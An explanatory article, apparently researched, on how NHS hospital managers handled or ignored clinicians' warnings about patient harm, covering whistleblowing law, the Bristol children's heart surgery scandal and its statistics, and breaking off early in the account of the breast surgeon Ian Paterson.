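# Hospital managers who ignored clinicians' safety warnings, and whether protecting dissent worked

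## How a clinician's warning travels through a hospital

England's National Health Service (NHS) runs its hospitals through NHS trusts, public bodies that each manage one or more hospitals and have their own board. Since the 1980s, doctors and nurses at several English hospitals have told managers that patients were dying or being injured avoidably, and the managers have done nothing or retaliated against them. The best-known cases concern children's heart surgery in Bristol, the breast surgeon Ian Paterson, who went on operating in the West Midlands until 2011, and the unit for newborn babies at the Countess of Chester Hospital, where the nurse Lucy Letby worked. Juries later convicted Letby of murdering seven babies. The public inquiry into events at Chester, led by Lady Justice Thirlwall, published its findings in September 2026. It found a "profound failure of management, governance and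 safeguarding" (Lowden, 2026, *Thirlwall Inquiry*).

Most reforms so far have focused on the person who raises the concern. Parliament gave whistleblowers a legal claim in 1998, and after a review in 2015 trusts appointed Freedom to Speak Up guardians, who receive staff concerns and see that they reach someone who can act. Whether that person then acts is a separate question, and the outcome of most cases depended on it. Companies that develop advanced AI face a similar problem, since they employ safety staff to warn of danger but leave the decision to executives.

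### From the ward to the board

A warning usually starts with a nurse or a consultant (a senior hospital doctor who has completed specialist training) who notices that patients are doing worse than they should. The NHS calls a report that patients are being harmed, or may be, a "concern". *Witness Statement of Professor David Oliver*, evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry from a consultant of 26 years' standing, points out that the professional regulators tell doctors and nurses they "must", not "should", raise concerns about risks to patients. The regulators also require doctors and nurses in management posts to listen to concerns, investigate them and act. But a consultant who has raised a concern can do little more alone. Consultants decide how to treat their own patients and can decline to send patients to a colleague they distrust, but they do not employ one another and cannot stop a colleague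 from working.

The concern goes next to the clinical lead, the consultant who organises a department while still treating patients in it. A nurse would normally go to the ward manager instead. A lead can review the case notes, put a run of deaths on the agenda of a departmental meeting, and ask a colleague to stop performing a particular procedure. If the colleague refuses, the lead has to take the concern to someone more senior.

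The first people with formal power are the medical director, the doctor on the trust's board who answers for its medical staff, and the nursing director, who does the same for nurses. The Department of Health's *Maintaining High Professional Standards in the Modern NHS* (2005) sets national rules for cases involving doctors and dentists. Under these rules, the chief executive registers every serious concern about a doctor, and the chair of the board names a non-executive director (a part-time board member whose role is to challenge those who run the trust) to keep the case moving. If the doctor is a consultant, the medical director manages the case and appoints an investigator, who has four weeks to establish the facts and five more days to report. The medical director can then drop the matter, send the doctor to a disciplinary or competence panel, or seek an outside assessment.

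Trusts can protect patients without waiting for any of this. As soon as someone raises a serious concern, the trust must urgently consider whether to limit the doctor's duties or exclude the doctor from the workplace. If the medical director concludes at any point that the doctor is a serious potential danger, the trust must tell the doctor's regulator. The rulebook is still in use, for example in Leeds Community Healthcare NHS Trust's *Maintaining High Professional Standards* (2026). NHS Resolution, the NHS body that advises employers on such cases, treats the rulebook as binding on all trusts except foundation trusts, which have more independence and a council of governors. Many foundation trusts have adopted it too. It does not cover nurses, whom trusts handle under their ordinary staff procedures.

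Managers have had reasons to hesitate before excluding a clinician from work. The National Audit Office (2003) found that English trusts excluded more than 1,000 clinical staff between April 2001 and July 2002. The excluded doctors were away for an average of 47 weeks on full pay, and only 40 per cent of them returned to work. The 2005 rulebook was meant to end this "suspension culture", and it includes a reminder that unfounded allegations can do lasting damage to a doctor's career. So a medical director with an alarming but uncertain report reads in the same document that the duty to protect patients is paramount and that trusts have been too quick to exclude people.

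Safeguarding rules, the procedures for protecting children and vulnerable adults, resolve that tension in favour of the patient because they start on suspicion, without waiting for proof. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026), the Health Secretary quoted to Parliament Thirlwall's phrase for the threshold, "Suspicion is enough." How a manager files a warning can therefore matter a great deal, because the manager's first job is to verify the allegation if it is an employment dispute, but to keep the suspected person away from patients if it is a safeguarding matter.

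The medical director and chief executive can also commission a review from their own staff or outside experts, and they can call the police. Anyone else can legally call the police too, but a consultant who does so against the executives' wishes acts without the hospital's backing.

The chief executive runs the trust and can overrule everyone below. In *Chapter 37* of the Thirlwall Inquiry, on managers, Thirlwall says that senior managers' job is to make sure the hospital achieves its core purpose, the accurate diagnosis and effective treatment of patients, and calls for them to work closely with clinicians. Chief executives also answer to people above them. Oliver gave evidence that whether managers keep their jobs often depends on meeting government targets and financial controls.

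The board, at the top of the hierarchy, combines executives and non-executives who share responsibility for every decision. Under NHS England's *Code of Governance*, in force since April 2023, the board takes final responsibility for failures in the quality of care. Non-executives should satisfy themselves that the clinical information they receive is sound, and ask for more when it is not. The board should also give staff a way to raise concerns in confidence and make sure an independent investigation follows. A trust may depart from these provisions if it explains why.

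Non-executives may have limited ability to check what executives tell them. Drawing on his own service on several NHS boards, Ham (2026) writes in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* that non-executives typically give three or four days a month, that most have no clinical expertise, and that they rely on the executives for information and advice. The people with the final say over a concern therefore tend to hear of it only at second or third hand, from the executives whose handling of it they are supposed to judge.

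### No-blame culture

A manager also has to decide what kind of problem a warning describes, and NHS policy supplies a default. No-blame culture (many in the NHS prefer "just culture") is the policy of treating errors as faults of the system so that staff will report them. The case for it is strong, because staff who expect punishment for an honest mistake will hide it, and then nobody learns from it. The law firm Bevan Brittan, in *Has the NHS "Just Culture" Pendulum Swung Too Far?* (2026), argues that the policy was never meant to excuse reckless or intentional conduct, but that some organisations have read it that way. Thirlwall listed the "no blame" culture among the wider failings of the NHS. The policy suits a nurse who reports her own slip with a syringe much better than a doctor who reports that a colleague is dangerous, because a manager who has learned to look for faults in the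 system may do that instead of investigating the colleague.

### The bodies outside the hospital

A clinician who cannot get the trust to act on a warning can go to several outside bodies, though none of them does quite what the clinician would want. Managers can call on these bodies too.

The General Medical Council (GMC) licenses the UK's doctors. It can bring a doctor before a tribunal that can suspend them during an investigation and eventually strike them off. The Nursing and Midwifery Council does the same for nurses. Both deal with individuals and cannot run or close a hospital department.

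The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects health and care providers in England and publishes ratings. It can attach conditions to a hospital's registration, shut a service or prosecute, but it does not discipline individual doctors. It is also responsible for enforcing the statutory duty of candour, which requires trusts to be open with patients about harm, though Oliver saw little sign that it had enforced the duty much.

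The medical royal colleges are the professional bodies for medical specialties such as surgery and paediatrics. They set standards, oversee training and offer trusts invited reviews, in which a small team of senior specialists visits a department and reports on it. The trust requests the review, agrees its terms with the college and receives the report, but the college cannot force the trust to follow its advice. An invited review can give a medical director expert knowledge that the hospital lacks, but it can also give a worried board a reason to wait before acting.

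NHS England, the national body that oversees the service, has the most direct power over boards. It appoints the chairs and non-executives of ordinary NHS trusts and holds them to account for the board's performance. In foundation trusts, the council of governors does both.

According to Raphael (2024), in *Witness Statement of Sybille Raphael*, England lacks a body whose main job is to deal with whistleblowers' concerns. Raphael, who was also giving evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, is legal director of Protect, a charity that advises whistleblowers. Scotland has an Independent National Whistleblowing Officer, who can investigate a concern when the local health board has failed to respond properly. In England a whistleblower could approach several regulators, but at the time of her statement none was responsible for making sure that employers treated whistleblowers well.

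### The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998

The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* protects whistleblowers in Great Britain through sections it added to an older employment statute. It protects workers who make a "protected disclosure", which is a disclosure that passes two tests.

One test is whether the worker discloses information and reasonably believes, even if mistakenly, that it tends to show wrongdoing or danger of a listed kind. The original list had six entries: a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to somebody's health or safety, damage to the environment, and the deliberate concealment of any of these. Clinicians mostly rely on the entry for health or safety. Since 2013 the worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest, which excludes most purely private grievances. This condition appears in the amended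 text, *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (2022).

The requirement for "information" is hard for doctors to meet. Raphael notes that tribunals look for specific facts, and that a difference of medical opinion or a dispute over how to share out scarce staff is less likely to qualify. Yet early warnings in medicine often look like differences of opinion, as when one surgeon thinks another's results are poor and the other disagrees.

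The second test concerns the recipient, and it gets harder the further the worker goes from the employer:

- For a disclosure to the employer, reasonable belief is enough.
- For a disclosure to an official regulator such as the CQC or the GMC, the worker must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within that regulator's remit.
- For a disclosure to anyone else, a newspaper for instance, the worker must not be acting for personal gain and must have behaved reasonably in all the circumstances. Usually the worker must also have tried the employer or a regulator already, or have had good reason to fear reprisals or a cover-up. The law relaxes some of these conditions when the failure is exceptionally serious.

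A worker who passes both tests gains two rights. The employer may not subject the worker to a detriment, meaning any disadvantage short of dismissal, such as a disciplinary charge, a blocked promotion or a campaign of bullying. If the employer dismisses the worker mainly because of the disclosure, the dismissal is automatically unfair, however short the worker's service, and there is no upper limit on compensation.

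Workers enforce both rights by suing the employer in an employment tribunal after the damage has happened. The closest thing to a quick remedy is interim relief, an order that can keep a dismissed worker's contract in force until the hearing. The worker has seven days to ask for it. When Raphael wrote in March 2024, the limit for other claims was three months less a day, which is awkward for someone still trying to get the original concern dealt with. Hearings commonly last five days or more, and few claims succeed. About 90 per cent of employers have a lawyer, compared with 45 per cent of workers whose claim is for whistleblowing alone.

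### Inaction and retaliation

After a clinician raises a concern, the trust may fail to act on it, leaving patients in danger, or it may punish the clinician. These failures are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but either can happen alone. A medical director can thank a consultant, promise to look into the matter and then leave a dangerous surgeon at work for years. A trust can also stop the surgeon and still drive out the consultant who raised the concern.

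The 1998 Act deals with retaliation and barely addresses inaction. Raphael states that the law sets no standard for how an employer should handle a concern and does not require the employer to investigate it. The tribunal decides whether the employer mistreated the worker and does not look into the concern for its own sake. A doctor can therefore win compensation without anyone having established whether the patients are safe.

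Protect's records suggest that neither failure is rare among people who seek its help. Of 931 NHS whistleblowers who contacted the charity from 2017 onwards, having already raised a concern, 31 per cent said their employer had ignored it, about 4 per cent said the employer had resolved it, and only eight people had been thanked. Of the NHS callers who had raised public interest concerns, 63 per cent had been treated badly in some way. These are not rates for the NHS as a whole, since a nurse whose manager fixes the problem has no reason to ring a helpline.

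Hospital managers and colleagues can also retaliate against a doctor who speaks up by using the procedures meant to protect patients from bad doctors. A trust can exclude the doctor from work or refer them to the GMC, whose investigations often take several years. Colleagues can file malicious incident reports, and one caller to Protect had been the subject of 17 after speaking up. Outsiders can find it hard to tell such a case from a genuine one because the paperwork is the same.

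To address inaction, Protect has also proposed a legal duty on employers to consider each whistleblowing concern and either investigate it or explain why they will not. The board would be answerable if the employer did neither.

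## Children's heart surgery in Bristol, 1984 to 1995

In 1984 the Department of Health made Bristol one of a small number of centres it funded to perform heart surgery on babies. Surgeons at the Bristol Royal Infirmary carried out the open-heart operations, in which a bypass machine does the work of the heart and lungs while the surgeon repairs the heart. The hospital had no full-time children's heart surgeon, and James Wisheart and Janardan Dhasmana also operated on adults. The children recovered in an intensive care unit shared with adults, and the children's cardiologists worked in a different hospital, up a steep hill.

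Most of what is known about the warnings comes from *Learning from Bristol* (2001), the report of the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry, a public inquiry chaired by Ian Kennedy. The inquiry took evidence from 577 witnesses, several of whom remembered the same conversations quite differently.

The first warnings came from Wales, which sent its sick babies to Bristol. In October 1986 Andrew Henderson, a Welsh professor of cardiology, wrote that people regarded Bristol as "at the bottom of the UK league for quality". The chief medical officer for Wales took this to Norman Halliday, medical secretary of the Supra Regional Services Advisory Group, the committee that advised ministers on the designated centres. Halliday did not pursue it. He told the inquiry that Henderson had supplied no evidence, and that he himself was wary because Wales wanted its own heart centre. When BBC Wales criticised the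 service the following year, the Bristol surgeons and cardiologists replied that their results were "at least equal" to those of other units. By their own figures, the death rate for babies under one was 26.5 per cent, against 21.8 per cent nationally. One of those who signed the reply later conceded that it was a "partial overstatement".

### Bolsin's first warnings

Stephen Bolsin joined the Infirmary as a consultant anaesthetist in September 1988. He had seen heart surgery at the Brompton Hospital in London, and noticed that in Bristol the operations took longer and the children spent longer on the bypass machine. He worried that this put them at greater risk.

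In the autumn of 1989 he took his worry to Cedric Prys-Roberts, the professor of anaesthesia, who advised him to keep a record. The heart unit's annual reports already gave some cause for alarm. In the report for 1988, the death rate for open-heart surgery on babies under one was 37.9 per cent. In the report for 1989/90 it was 37.5 per cent, compared with a national figure of 18.8 per cent. These reports circulated inside the hospital, but nobody had a duty to respond to them.

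On 7 August 1990, Bolsin wrote to John Roylance, who ran the Bristol hospitals and would shortly become chief executive of the new trust. The letter was mainly about a statement in the application for trust status that Bolsin thought misleading, but he also described the death rate for babies under one as "one of the highest in the country" and asked for the problem to be addressed. He sent copies to the chair of the health authority and the chair of the hospital's medical committee. Roylance telephoned Bolsin about the trust application but did nothing about the deaths. Roylance later said that he had not read the letter as a request for an investigation, and the inquiry doubted that Bolsin had made his message clear and strong enough.

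According to Bolsin, Wisheart then called him in and rebuked him for taking the matter to "outsiders". Wisheart denied that the meeting took place, though another senior anaesthetist remembered him being annoyed about the letter. Bolsin was in an awkward position because Wisheart was the senior heart surgeon and worked closely with Roylance. Wisheart was also, at various times, medical director, a clinical director and chair of the medical committee, and in 1992 he held all three posts. The NHS had a procedure for concerns about a doctor, known as the "Three Wise Men", but people understood it to be mainly for doctors who were ill, and Wisheart at one time held two of the three positions that supplied the wise men.

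So Bolsin mostly bypassed the people in charge. He said that the president of the national anaesthetists' association, who also worked in Bristol, told him at a 1991 meeting of heart anaesthetists to "keep his head down". That July he drafted minutes of an audit meeting (where doctors review their results) that recorded a view that mortality had been close to "crisis proportions". A fellow anaesthetist told him not to circulate them or keep minutes again.

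In mid-1991 the surgeons produced a table showing that 32.2 per cent of babies had died after open-heart surgery between 1984 and 1989, against 21.2 per cent nationally, but that the Bristol rate had fallen to 12.8 per cent in 1990. The unit seemed to be improving, but in 1991 the rate rose again to 30 per cent.

### *Private Eye* and the advisory group

In early 1992 Prys-Roberts told Roylance that Bolsin had data to show him. Prys-Roberts remembered Roylance promising to deal with it, but Roylance remembered a discussion about appointing a surgeon. Bolsin also saw the general manager for surgery, who got the impression that he had a "worry" rather than a serious concern.

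Between February and November 1992, *Private Eye*, a satirical magazine that also does investigative reporting, published six articles by Phil Hammond, a doctor, criticising the unit. Bolsin met Hammond in April and showed him provisional figures, but said he did not know at the time that Hammond wrote the articles. Two of the articles had appeared before the meeting, so it cannot have been their source.

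The articles brought the deaths to the attention of people who could have intervened. The trust's chairman said board members had discussed them informally, though the minutes do not record it. When a parent whose child was about to have surgery read the articles and worried, the NHS's national management wrote to Roylance. Wisheart drafted the reply, which indicated that Bristol's results were good.

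The articles also prompted John Zorab, medical director of another Bristol hospital, to write to Sir Terence English, a heart surgeon who had just stepped down as president of the Royal College of Surgeons and who sat on the advisory group. English went back to a report that the college had just delivered. Its figures showed that Bristol had worse results than any other centre, yet it recommended that Bristol keep its designation. English told Halliday that he had reservations. He remembered specifically mentioning the death rates, while Halliday remembered a conversation about the number of operations. In July 1992 the group decided to end designation for the service altogether. Nobody had told its chair or the other members about Zorab's letter or what English's reservations were. The group could not stop a hospital from operating, and Bristol continued to do so.

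### The audit figures

In July 1992 Bolsin and Andrew Black, a university anaesthetist, began to tabulate the results for 233 children who had open-heart surgery in 1991 and 1992. They found high death rates for three common heart defects. Over the next 18 months Bolsin showed figures to the professors of heart surgery and general surgery, a heart surgeon new to the university, and the head of the trust's new heart directorate, among others. Most were troubled, and several told him to check his figures and share them with the two surgeons concerned.

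Bolsin never took his figures to Wisheart or Dhasmana. He told a colleague that he feared losing access to the data. The inquiry accepted that he was in awe of Wisheart and perhaps afraid of him, but found it harder to understand why he did not approach Dhasmana, who was openly self-critical. Dhasmana had stopped performing one operation on newborns in September 1992 after five babies died. He went to Birmingham to learn from a surgeon with better results, tried again, and gave the operation up in 1993. Bolsin's figures misclassified four deaths, which was a significant error, but the inquiry judged them broadly accurate and pointed out that he was trying to start a discussion, not publish a paper.

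Several attempts at that discussion failed. In December 1993 the professor of heart surgery, Gianni Angelini, and the professor of surgery, John Farndon, went to see Wisheart. Angelini later told a colleague that Wisheart had spoken to them "like a couple of schoolboys", whereas Wisheart remembered discussing a new appointment and hearing no concerns. At a meeting of the children's heart doctors in January 1994, a junior consultant presented hastily prepared numbers, mixed up two age groups, and sat down after colleagues told him his data must be rubbish. Bolsin attended but presented nothing. In April Chris Monk, the head of anaesthesia, arranged a private dinner for Wisheart, Bolsin and Angelini and asked whether anyone had concerns about the children's surgery. Neither Bolsin nor Angelini answered, and the conversation turned to football. Three days later Wisheart told the trust board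 that the unit was getting excellent results with children.

That summer all six children's anaesthetists signed drafts of a letter that described the death rate for one operation on newborns as "unacceptably high" and asked for a review. Monk took it to Roylance, who said the issue was clinical and therefore for clinicians to resolve. Roylance later said that he had not seen the letter until he retired, and that he would have acted quickly if he had seen it sooner. The inquiry found that Monk had shown him the letter and tried to get him to read it, but that Roylance had refused.

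In December 1993 Bolsin spoke to a medical officer at the Department of Health, but two months later he wrote to her that the trust had committed itself to improvement and that there seemed little benefit in further investigation for now. In July 1994 he gave an envelope of figures to another of the department's medical officers, Peter Doyle, in a taxi. Doyle put it in a filing cabinet without reading it, but he wrote to ask for reassurance. Roylance replied that a new surgeon and a move to the Children's Hospital were on the way and that the board was aware of the problem, although in fact nobody had told the board.

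### The operation on Joshua Loveday

Joshua Loveday was 18 months old and needed an arterial switch, an operation for children born with the two main arteries from the heart connected the wrong way round. Dhasmana had given up the operation in newborns but still performed it on older children. In December 1994 the heart doctors agreed, at a meeting Bolsin did not attend, that he should continue.

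Angelini told Wisheart on 6 January 1995 that it would be unwise to go ahead with Joshua's operation, and repeated this in writing four days later. On 11 January, the day before the operation, Bolsin alerted Doyle, and nine doctors met to decide whether to proceed. They agreed to consider only clinical factors. Joshua's cardiologist said the case was urgent, and everyone accepted that Dhasmana's results with older children were within the acceptable range. Bolsin had no clinical objection, but he dissented for what Wisheart remembered as "institutional reasons".

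Wisheart knew that Roylance was considering an independent review of the whole service, but he did not tell the meeting. He later explained that he had not wanted to put more pressure on Dhasmana. The inquiry had "little doubt" that the doctors would have made other arrangements for Joshua if they had known. Roylance treated the decision as one for the clinicians. Nobody told Joshua's parents that the meeting had taken place.

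Dhasmana operated on 12 January, and Joshua died. Doyle then wrote to Roylance that further heart surgery on babies would be "extremely inadvisable" and pressed him to hurry the review. Roylance asked Wisheart to organise the review, although it would examine Wisheart's own work. The two outside specialists visited on 10 February. Wisheart told the inquiry that he first learned of Bolsin's audit figures that day, more than six years after Bolsin arrived in Bristol.

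The reviewers found confusion in intensive care, and their first draft placed Wisheart among the higher-risk surgeons. The trust agreed to send urgent complex cases elsewhere and to postpone the non-urgent ones until a new children's heart surgeon, Ashwinikumar Pawade, started in May. Wisheart stopped operating on children, except former patients whose parents asked for him.

### How many more children died

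The inquiry's statisticians estimated that between 30 and 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery in Bristol between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical unit elsewhere in England. These "excess deaths" are the difference between two totals, so they don't show which children would have lived. Bristol's death rate was roughly double the rate elsewhere in five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994. Other centres improved over that period while Bristol did not, so there was no sudden deterioration to notice.

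Aylin, Alves and colleagues (2001) published a version of this comparison in *The Lancet*, titled *Comparison of UK paediatric cardiac surgical performance by analysis of routinely collected data*. They took records from all 12 major UK centres and used the results at the other 11 to calculate how many deaths to expect in Bristol. They did this separately for a register kept by heart surgeons and for the NHS's administrative records of hospital stays.

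| Open-heart surgery on children under one, Bristol, 1991–95 | Surgeons' register | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 43 | 41 |
| Expected deaths (deaths minus excess) | 24.0 | 16.9 |
| Excess deaths | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| 95% interval for the excess | 2 to 32 | 12 to 34 |
| Deaths divided by expected deaths | 1.8 | 2.4 |

In both sources, Bristol's death rate was around double that of the other centres. Their estimates of excess deaths are lower than the inquiry's, whose range is at the top end of their intervals or just above it, so "about double" is a safer summary than any single count. Aylin and colleagues found no strong evidence of excess deaths among older children or in operations that did not need the bypass machine. They concluded that neither chance, poor data nor sicker patients could explain a gap this large.

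The inquiry also asked teams of doctors and nurses to read the notes of 80 children, chosen to include more of the youngest children and those who had died. The reviewers judged that about 30 per cent had received less than adequate care, and that in 9 per cent this might have affected the outcome. They found late diagnosis, long waits for surgery, little input from cardiologists and disorganised intensive care, and seldom traced the problem to one clinician.

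### When a running tally would have raised the alarm

All of these comparisons were made after the fact. A hospital needs to spot poor results while the operations are still going on, which is statistically difficult because a small unit can have a bad year by chance, and someone who rechecks the figures every few months will eventually see a false alarm. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a method designed for this problem to the Bristol data.

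The method keeps a score that compares two hypotheses. One is that the unit is performing at the national average, and the other is that it is much worse, for instance that a child's odds of dying are doubled. If the national risk is 18.8 per cent, doubled odds correspond to a risk of 31.6 per cent. A death is then 1.68 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, and a survival only 0.84 times as likely. Taking logarithms turns these ratios into points that can be added up. Each death adds 0.52 to the score and each survival subtracts 0.17. Over a run of *n* operations with *d* deaths and a national risk *p*, the change in the score is

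*d* × ln 2 − *n* × ln(1 + *p*).

The alarm goes off when the score reaches 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 99), which keeps the chance of a false alarm to about 1 in 100.

As an illustration, a unit with Bristol's death rates might perform a round 40 operations a year. At the rate in the report for 1988, about 15 of the 40 babies would die, against an expected 7.5, and the score would rise from zero to 3.5. That is worrying but could still be bad luck. The rate in the report for 1989/90 is nearly the same, so another 40 operations would take the score to 7.0, well past the alarm level. The falsely reassuring results of 1990 would mean 5 deaths against an expected 6.3, and would lower the score by only 2.4 points after the alarm had already been raised.

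From 1984 to 1987 Bristol's death rate was 27 per cent, against 22 per cent nationally, which is closer to the average than to doubled odds. A score begun in 1984 would therefore have drifted slightly downwards at first and taken longer to reach the threshold than one begun later. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, a paper from 2000, avoids this with a related chart whose score cannot fall below zero, so a unit cannot build up credit from earlier years. The national figures also reached hospitals about 18 months late. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that, with reasonable settings, the test could have raised the alarm in Bristol after the 1991 surgeons' register was published.

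The tally would have signalled a problem long before the operation on Joshua Loveday, but after Bolsin, an anaesthetist who had watched the operations, wrote to Roylance. It could have given him a result that did not depend on his standing in the hospital or his own spreadsheet. Somebody would still have had to run the test and act on it, and nobody in the NHS had that job.

### The club, the board and the bodies outside

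The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry criticised individuals but largely blamed the way the hospital and the wider NHS worked, describing the events as "not an account of bad people". Its best-known phrase, "club culture", meant that a few long-serving people around Roylance held most of the power and everyone else was either in the club or outside it. Roylance used to tell his staff, "don't give me your problems, give me your solutions". A former director of the trust gave evidence that careers depended on fitting in and that colleagues saw challenges to policy as disloyal.

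The inquiry said that Roylance relied too heavily on Wisheart and should have sought a second opinion. It strongly criticised Wisheart for misleading the board in April 1994, and found that he could not judge complaints about his own work objectively. It also found that Margaret Maisey, who was both director of operations and the trust's nurse adviser, had let the nurses down. No nurse took concerns about the surgery to the trust's senior figures. Two theatre sisters who were unhappy about the switch operations felt they could only refuse to take part in them.

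The inquiry found no evidence that the board's chair or non-executive directors responded to any concern before 1994. They depended on Roylance for advice, and he depended on Wisheart, so the board in effect got its information about the surgeons from one of them. Robert McKinlay, who became chair in July 1994, pressed for an outside review. He said the board had no tradition of looking at the results of treatment.

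Each outside body assumed that another was monitoring the quality of care. The advisory group thought the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons were doing it, and the college thought the advisory group or the trust was. The inquiry concluded, "No one was doing it." The college did inspect the Infirmary, but only to see whether it was suitable for training surgeons, and its inspectors did not look at how many patients died. The inquiry criticised Halliday, English and Doyle by name, and faulted Doyle for a "seriously inappropriate response" to the envelope.

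The inquiry judged Bolsin more favourably, with some reservations about his methods. It noted that no one had ever told him he was wrong to collect the figures. His colleagues told him to verify them and discuss them openly, promised to speak to Roylance or Wisheart, and in several cases did so. The main failure at Bristol was therefore a failure to act. There was also hostility, which seems to have done harm by persuading Bolsin to avoid the people he needed to convince. The inquiry concluded that he had not always acted wisely, but that "he persisted and he was right to do so".

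### The managers' defence

Roylance argued in his defence that the quality of surgery was a clinical matter and should be left to clinicians. Government reforms had encouraged managers to bring doctors into management and give them responsibility, and Roylance, a radiologist by training, believed that doctors would accept this only if he left their clinical decisions alone. The inquiry called him "thoughtful and principled", but it thought that his defence failed in the summer of 1994, when Monk asked him to step in. Roylance could hardly have been protecting the doctors' independence when the doctors themselves wanted his help.

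Wisheart and others argued that the data were too poor to support any conclusion. The numbers were small and the national register had many flaws. Spiegelhalter, Aylin and colleagues (2001), in *Commissioned Analysis of Surgical Performance Using Routine Data*, described the quality of the sources as mediocre even with the resources of a public inquiry behind them. The inquiry accepted that the surgeons could not have reached an unequivocal verdict on themselves from statistics alone. It still thought that the figures for 1987 to 1989 could have given them reason to stop and take stock by 1990, and that the unit had questions to answer by 1992 at the latest. Poor data can be a reason to collect better data, and the people who made this argument did not ask for an outside check. Halliday argued that he could not act on the warning from Wales in 1986 because it came without figures, and that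 he could not act on Bristol's death rates in 1992 because figures were of no particular value without analysis or someone telling him that there was a problem.

The inquiry's statisticians found that the mix of cases did not account for Bristol's higher death rate, which was high even without the two riskiest types of operation. Wisheart's main argument was that Bristol operated on sicker children. This is often a fair objection to league tables, since a surgeon who accepts the hardest cases will lose more patients, but the inquiry received no independent evidence that it applied to Bristol. Some of the children may well have been sicker by the time of surgery, but partly because Bristol had made them wait. A quarter of the excess deaths were among children whose operations clustered just before their first birthday, and the inquiry concluded that the unit had scheduled them before they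 became too old to count towards its designation.

The General Medical Council heard the case before the public inquiry began. In 1998 it found Roylance guilty of serious professional misconduct. According to Casemine's *Duty and Accountability*, the finding centred on his failure to act on the high death rates. The council struck Roylance and Wisheart off the medical register and barred Dhasmana from operating on children for three years.

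Roylance appealed to the Privy Council, which then heard doctors' appeals against the GMC. According to Medical Law Reports' *Roylance v General Medical Council* (1999), the questions before the three judges included whether the hearing had appeared biased, whether misconduct outside clinical work could count as professional misconduct, and whether erasure from the register was an appropriate penalty. The judges upheld the GMC's decision. They defined misconduct as an act or omission that falls short of what is proper in the circumstances, and held that it must be serious and connected with the profession of medicine. Roylance's conduct met this test because a doctor who does purely administrative work in a hospital still has a doctor's duties, so he kept his when he became chief executive.

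The public inquiry disagreed with the Privy Council. It thought that a doctor who moves into senior management should be able to exchange the duty to individual patients for a manager's duty to all of them, and it criticised Roylance purely as a manager. Both positions have odd consequences. On the Privy Council's view, the GMC could strike off Roylance because he was a doctor, but could have done nothing to a chief executive with an accountancy degree who behaved the same way. Neither would answer to a professional regulator on the inquiry's view, since none existed for managers. The inquiry recommended that senior managers undergo regular appraisal and revalidation, as doctors would.

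### What changed afterwards

Bolsin moved to Australia in 1996 and became director of anaesthesia at the hospital in Geelong, near Melbourne. The inquiry said that the new Public Interest Disclosure Act would not have protected him if he had gone public, and called for an amendment. This was too pessimistic, because the Act can cover disclosures to the press. However, it would not have made Roylance investigate.

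The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Final Report Summary* (2001) recommended that hospitals and staff have a duty of candour to patients. The inquiry wanted patients to be able to see how a hospital or a consultant's unit performs, and an independent body to watch for patterns of poor results. Staff who reported an error or a near miss within 48 hours would be immune from discipline, while those who failed to report one might be disciplined. The inquiry also proposed abolishing clinical negligence lawsuits, because it thought fear of blame kept people quiet.

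The immunity, like no-blame culture in general, would have done little for someone like Bolsin, who was reporting a colleague's results. The proposals for published results and outside monitoring came closer to what he needed.

The report made 198 recommendations (Hansard, 2001). The government accepted most of them, according to the Health Foundation, a health charity and research body. It rejected some of the stronger ones, including a proposal that whole trusts should periodically have to prove that they were fit to provide care.

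The children's surgery had already changed. Pawade arrived in May 1995, and in October the open-heart operations moved to the Children's Hospital, where the cardiologists were. Aylin, Bottle and colleagues (2004), in *Paediatric cardiac surgical mortality in England after Bristol*, followed the results in hospital records up to March 2002. In Bristol, the share of babies under one who died within 30 days of open-heart surgery fell from 29 per cent between 1991 and 1995 to 3 per cent between 1999 and 2002. The rate for all English centres also fell, from 12 to 4 per cent, so some of Bristol's improvement would probably have happened anyway. But Bristol's rate went from more than double the national rate to slightly below it, and Aylin and colleagues found no sign that this was because Bristol took on easier cases.

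## The breast surgeon Ian Paterson, 1998 to 2011

In 1998 Solihull Hospital, near Birmingham, appointed Ian Paterson to operate on women with breast cancer. He had trained as a general surgeon and specialised at first in blood vessels. His previous employer, Good Hope Hospital, had suspended him in 1996 after he exposed a patient to serious risk, then made him work under supervision for a time. A Good Hope manager phoned one of Solihull's medical directors about this, but the surgeon in charge of the appointment did not recall being told. Solihull had only one other breast surgeon, was missing its waiting-time targets and had struggled to recruit.

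Most of what is known about the warnings comes from two investigations, neither of which could compel anyone to give evidence. The trust that ran the hospital, later called Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust, commissioned the first from Ian Kennedy, who had chaired the Bristol inquiry. He interviewed 66 witnesses for his *Review of the Response of Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust* (2013). The government set up the second, the Paterson Inquiry, in 2017 under Graham James, then Bishop of Norwich. It took evidence from 211 patients or their relatives, and its *Report of the Independent Inquiry into the Issues raised by Paterson* (2020) also covers the private hospitals where Paterson worked.

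### Incomplete and needless operations

A mastectomy removes the breast tissue and leaves a flat chest wall. Paterson sometimes left a good deal of tissue behind but still recorded the operation as a mastectomy. He told colleagues that he left only fat, for the sake of the woman's appearance. This became known as a "cleavage-sparing mastectomy", but breast surgeons recognised no such operation. Doctors told Kennedy that breast tissue left behind in this way carries a 30 to 40 per cent risk of cancer over ten years. If cancer comes back at the site of the surgery, about one woman in four dies of it.

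Paterson's colleagues could see the problem in individual patients, whereas Bolsin had needed statistics to make his case in Bristol. The oncologists, who treat cancer with drugs and radiotherapy, examined the women after surgery. Some had enough breast tissue left for a mammogram. Others went back to Paterson for "shaves", operations to remove more tissue. A shave can make sense after a lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour and its surroundings, but a real mastectomy should leave nothing to shave. From 2007 the team also saw cancers return.

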